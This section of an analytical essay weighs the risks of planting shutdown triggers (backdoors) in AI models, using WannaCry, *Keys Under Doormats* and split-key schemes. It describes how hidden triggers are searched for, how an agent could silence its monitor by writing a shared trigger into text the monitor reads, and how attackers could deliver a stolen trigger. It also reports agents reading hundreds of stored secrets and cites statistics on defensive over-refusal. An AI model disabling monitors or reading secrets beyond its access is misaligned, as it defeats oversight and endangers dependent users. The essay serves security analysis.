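### How an outsider stopped WannaCry

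An outsider found the stop condition in WannaCry, the ransom program mentioned earlier. When WannaCry spread around the world on May 12, 2017, each copy first tried to contact a long, nonsensical web address, and it locked files and spread further only if it got no reply.

Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, ran a sample of WannaCry and noticed it trying to reach a web address that nobody had registered. He bought the address for about ten dollars, hoping to count the infected machines, and new infections stopped locking files. In a blog post the next day, he admitted he hadn't known this would happen. The post suggests that WannaCry's makers meant the address to test whether a researcher was studying their program. Analysts often run malware on a sealed-off computer that fakes a reply from every address, so a reply from an unregistered one would have been a sign that the program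 was being studied.

Hutchins found WannaCry's stop condition within hours, without knowing it had one. Other people then flooded the web address that WannaCry checked with traffic, trying to take it offline so that WannaCry would start locking files again.

A trained trigger would be harder to find than WannaCry's kill switch. WannaCry contacted its kill-switch domain every time it ran, so anyone watching the network could see the address, while a model with a trigger behaves normally until it receives the trigger. Someone with the weights would have to search for it with a scanner like Microsoft's, and someone with only black-box access would have to guess among an enormous number of strings. If the weights stay private, someone stealing the key is a bigger danger than someone finding the trigger by testing. If the developer publishes the weights, both are serious dangers.

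WannaCry is also evidence that a trigger key could be stolen. It spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows, using EternalBlue, a hacking tool that the NSA had developed and kept secret. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool and published it in April 2017, a month before the attack. An AI company would need to guard its trigger key better than the NSA guarded EternalBlue.

### The argument of *Keys Under Doormats*

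In 2015 the computer scientists Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson and thirteen colleagues set out the general case against built-in access in *Keys Under Doormats*. American and British officials wanted technology companies to guarantee that the police could read encrypted messages when the law allowed it. Abelson and colleagues objected that this would damage everybody's security, mainly for three reasons:

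- Companies would have to abandon good practices, such as deleting encryption keys straight after use so that nobody can steal them later.
- The access system would make software more complicated, and complicated software has more flaws.
- The keys would sit in a few places, which would become extremely attractive targets.

They also asked which governments would get access, since many would make the same demand of a company that sells worldwide.

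Each point applies to shutdown triggers to some extent. Keeping backdoors out of AI models is good practice, and companies that buy models may scan for them. If reputable developers planted backdoors too, a buyer who found one would have trouble telling a safety feature from sabotage. Attackers would have a reason to steal the key, and the developer would need extra tests to check that later training had neither removed the trigger nor made it fire on similar text.

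But the police would have used their access thousands of times a year, through many officials, so the keys would have had to be kept on or near a network. A developer might never use its shutdown key, and could keep it on an offline computer in a safe. If the key could only stop the model, a thief also couldn't use it to read anyone's private messages. *Keys Under Doormats* is therefore a stronger argument against a trigger that gives its holder control of the model than against one that only stops it.

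### Who might get the key

| Who | How they might get it | If it only stops the model | If it gives control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | Helped to plant it, or looks after it | Sabotage or blackmail the company | Sell access to customers' agents |
| Foreign spies | Hacking, bribery or a legal order | Save it for a crisis, then disable services | Collect information for years |
| Rival developer | A former employee, or a search of leaked weights | Make the product look unreliable | Copy customers' secrets |
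| Criminals | Buying it from a thief | Switch off AI security tools before a break-in | Order agents to send money or data |
| Another AI system | Reading the company's stored secrets | Disable models that monitor it | Make other models work for it |

The last row has a partial precedent. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents read hundreds of secrets from the company's cloud credential store, and a trigger key kept there could have been among them. Companies also use AI models to monitor other AI models. If a developer planted the same trigger in an agent and its monitor, an agent that learned the trigger could stop the monitor by writing it in text the monitor had to read.

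Outsiders could learn a trigger without stealing it if the company published it by mistake. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* describes how a packaging error in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, exposed about 512,000 lines of internal source code, which people rapidly copied across the code-sharing site GitHub. Within a day, criminals were using interest in the leak to spread malware. Any trigger phrase in that code would have become permanently public.

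The last two columns of the table describe very different levels of risk. If a thief can only stop a model, each use interrupts a service and is likely to start an investigation. With a trigger that lets them command the model, such as the safe mode Aaronson suggested, a thief could tell it to keep working and quietly do something extra. Juniper's intruders went undetected for about three years in much the same way. A commanding trigger also gets more dangerous as models gain access to more accounts and machines, because the thief can use them too. Stopping a model becomes more damaging only as people come to depend on it.

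### What a sudden stop could do

A stop can still do serious harm. Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort 60 test results an hour, and 2% of them need urgent attention. If the model goes silent and staff take twelve hours to find out why, as the operator of the Wikipedia agent did, 720 results will pile up, about 14 of them urgent. If an alarm sounds after five minutes and a doctor takes over, only five results have to wait. These figures are invented, but the harm from a real stop would also depend mostly on how soon people notice and whether they can do the work themselves.

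WannaCry gives an idea of what happens when many hospitals lose their computers at once. According to Britain's National Audit Office, it disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. In five areas, patients had to travel further for emergency treatment. Some of the disrupted trusts had no infected machines but switched systems off as a precaution. WannaCry locked whole computers, so losing an AI model should do less damage for now. But hospitals using the same model could all lose it in the same hour, which would make it harder for them to take one another's patients.

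Silent failures are the hardest to deal with. In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, Olejnik considers an automated audit that uses Claude to decide which checks to run on a document. If the document contained the test string, Claude would stop before any checks ran, and the record could look like that of an audit that finished normally. The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns programmers that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so a system that watches only for errors will miss it.

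Security teams would be especially exposed because they read material that attackers have written. An intruder could put a stolen trigger in a malicious file, and any AI scanner built on the model containing that trigger would stop responding when it opened the file. If the scanner's owner had set it up to treat no response as "nothing found", the file would get through. Cohen and ESET both advise companies to send files that stop the scanner to another kind of check.

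Even scattered refusals hinder defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber defence contest and found that AI models refused 12.2% of requests. They refused 30.5% of those containing words like "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of similar requests without such words. These refusals were spread over the whole contest, whereas an attacker with a shutdown trigger could stop a model completely at a time of their choosing.

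A leaked trigger might also work more reliably against honest users than against an escaped copy, because an attacker would find it easier to deliver than the developer would. A developer hunting for an escaped copy may not know what the copy reads, but an attacker who wants to disable a hospital's model can write to the hospital's public email address or fill in its appointment form.

### Limiting the damage

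Supporters of shutdown triggers can answer much of this by designing the trigger and its key more carefully. The simplest measure is to plant only triggers that stop the model. The developer gives up the benefits of a safe mode but avoids the worst outcome of a theft. A developer that cannot tell its own commands from a thief's has good reason to accept that loss.

Signatures would stop people from turning one observed trigger into new ones, and if the signed message named a particular model, replaying it would not affect other models. But signatures would make the trigger more complicated, and someone reading the weights might notice it. They also wouldn't help if someone stole the signing key or, as happened at Juniper, replaced the matching public key.

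A developer could also give each customer's deployment its own key, so that a thief who stole one key could stop only that customer's model. This would be very expensive for a large AI service, because one loaded copy of the weights normally serves many customers at once, and separate triggers need separate weights. A model with a trillion weights takes at least 25 chips just to hold in memory, so separate copies for 1,000 customers would tie up at least 25,000 chips even when nobody was using them. It makes more sense to have one key for each version of a model, plus individual keys for the few organisations that run the weights on their own machines.

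Separate keys also make an escape harder to deal with. The developer would have to know which deployment the escaped copy came from, or else broadcast every key and risk shutting down every customer's model. If the developer kept all 1,000 keys in one place, a thief might take the whole list.

The remaining measure is to split the signing key among several people, using Shamir's method or a similar one. Suppose any three of five keyholders can produce a trigger, and each has a 5% chance of losing their share to a thief. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least three shares is

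10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.12%,

compared with 5% for a key that one person holds. Splitting can also make the key easier to use in a hurry. If each person has an 80% chance of being reachable within the hour, the chance of reaching at least three of the five is 94%.

These figures depend heavily on the risk to each share being independent of the risk to the others. If all five people work for the same company and keep their shares on its computers, a single break-in could expose every share. Keyholders in different organisations or countries would be safer from a single break-in, but they would take longer to agree that a shutdown was justified. The developer could save time by having them sign a shutdown message in advance, but a thief who copied that message could then trigger the shutdown without any of the shares.

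If the developer filtered shutdown signals out of the text its own servers pass to the model, most customers would be safe even if the key leaked. Signing the triggers makes the filter less risky, because the filter needs only the public key, which can't produce a trigger. The developer would still have to stop intruders from tampering with the filter.

Customers who run the weights on their own machines, such as a hospital that won't send patients' records to an outside company, would be the most exposed to a stolen trigger, because the developer's filter doesn't cover them. But their copies may also be among the easiest to steal, since only the customer's own security protects them, so a developer would struggle to justify leaving the trigger out.

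None of these measures restrains someone entitled to use the key. A government could order the keyholders to shut down a model that a foreign hospital or army relied on, and a correctly signed message would work just as it would in a real escape. Foreign buyers who knew this might choose a model from another country, or insist on one without a trigger.
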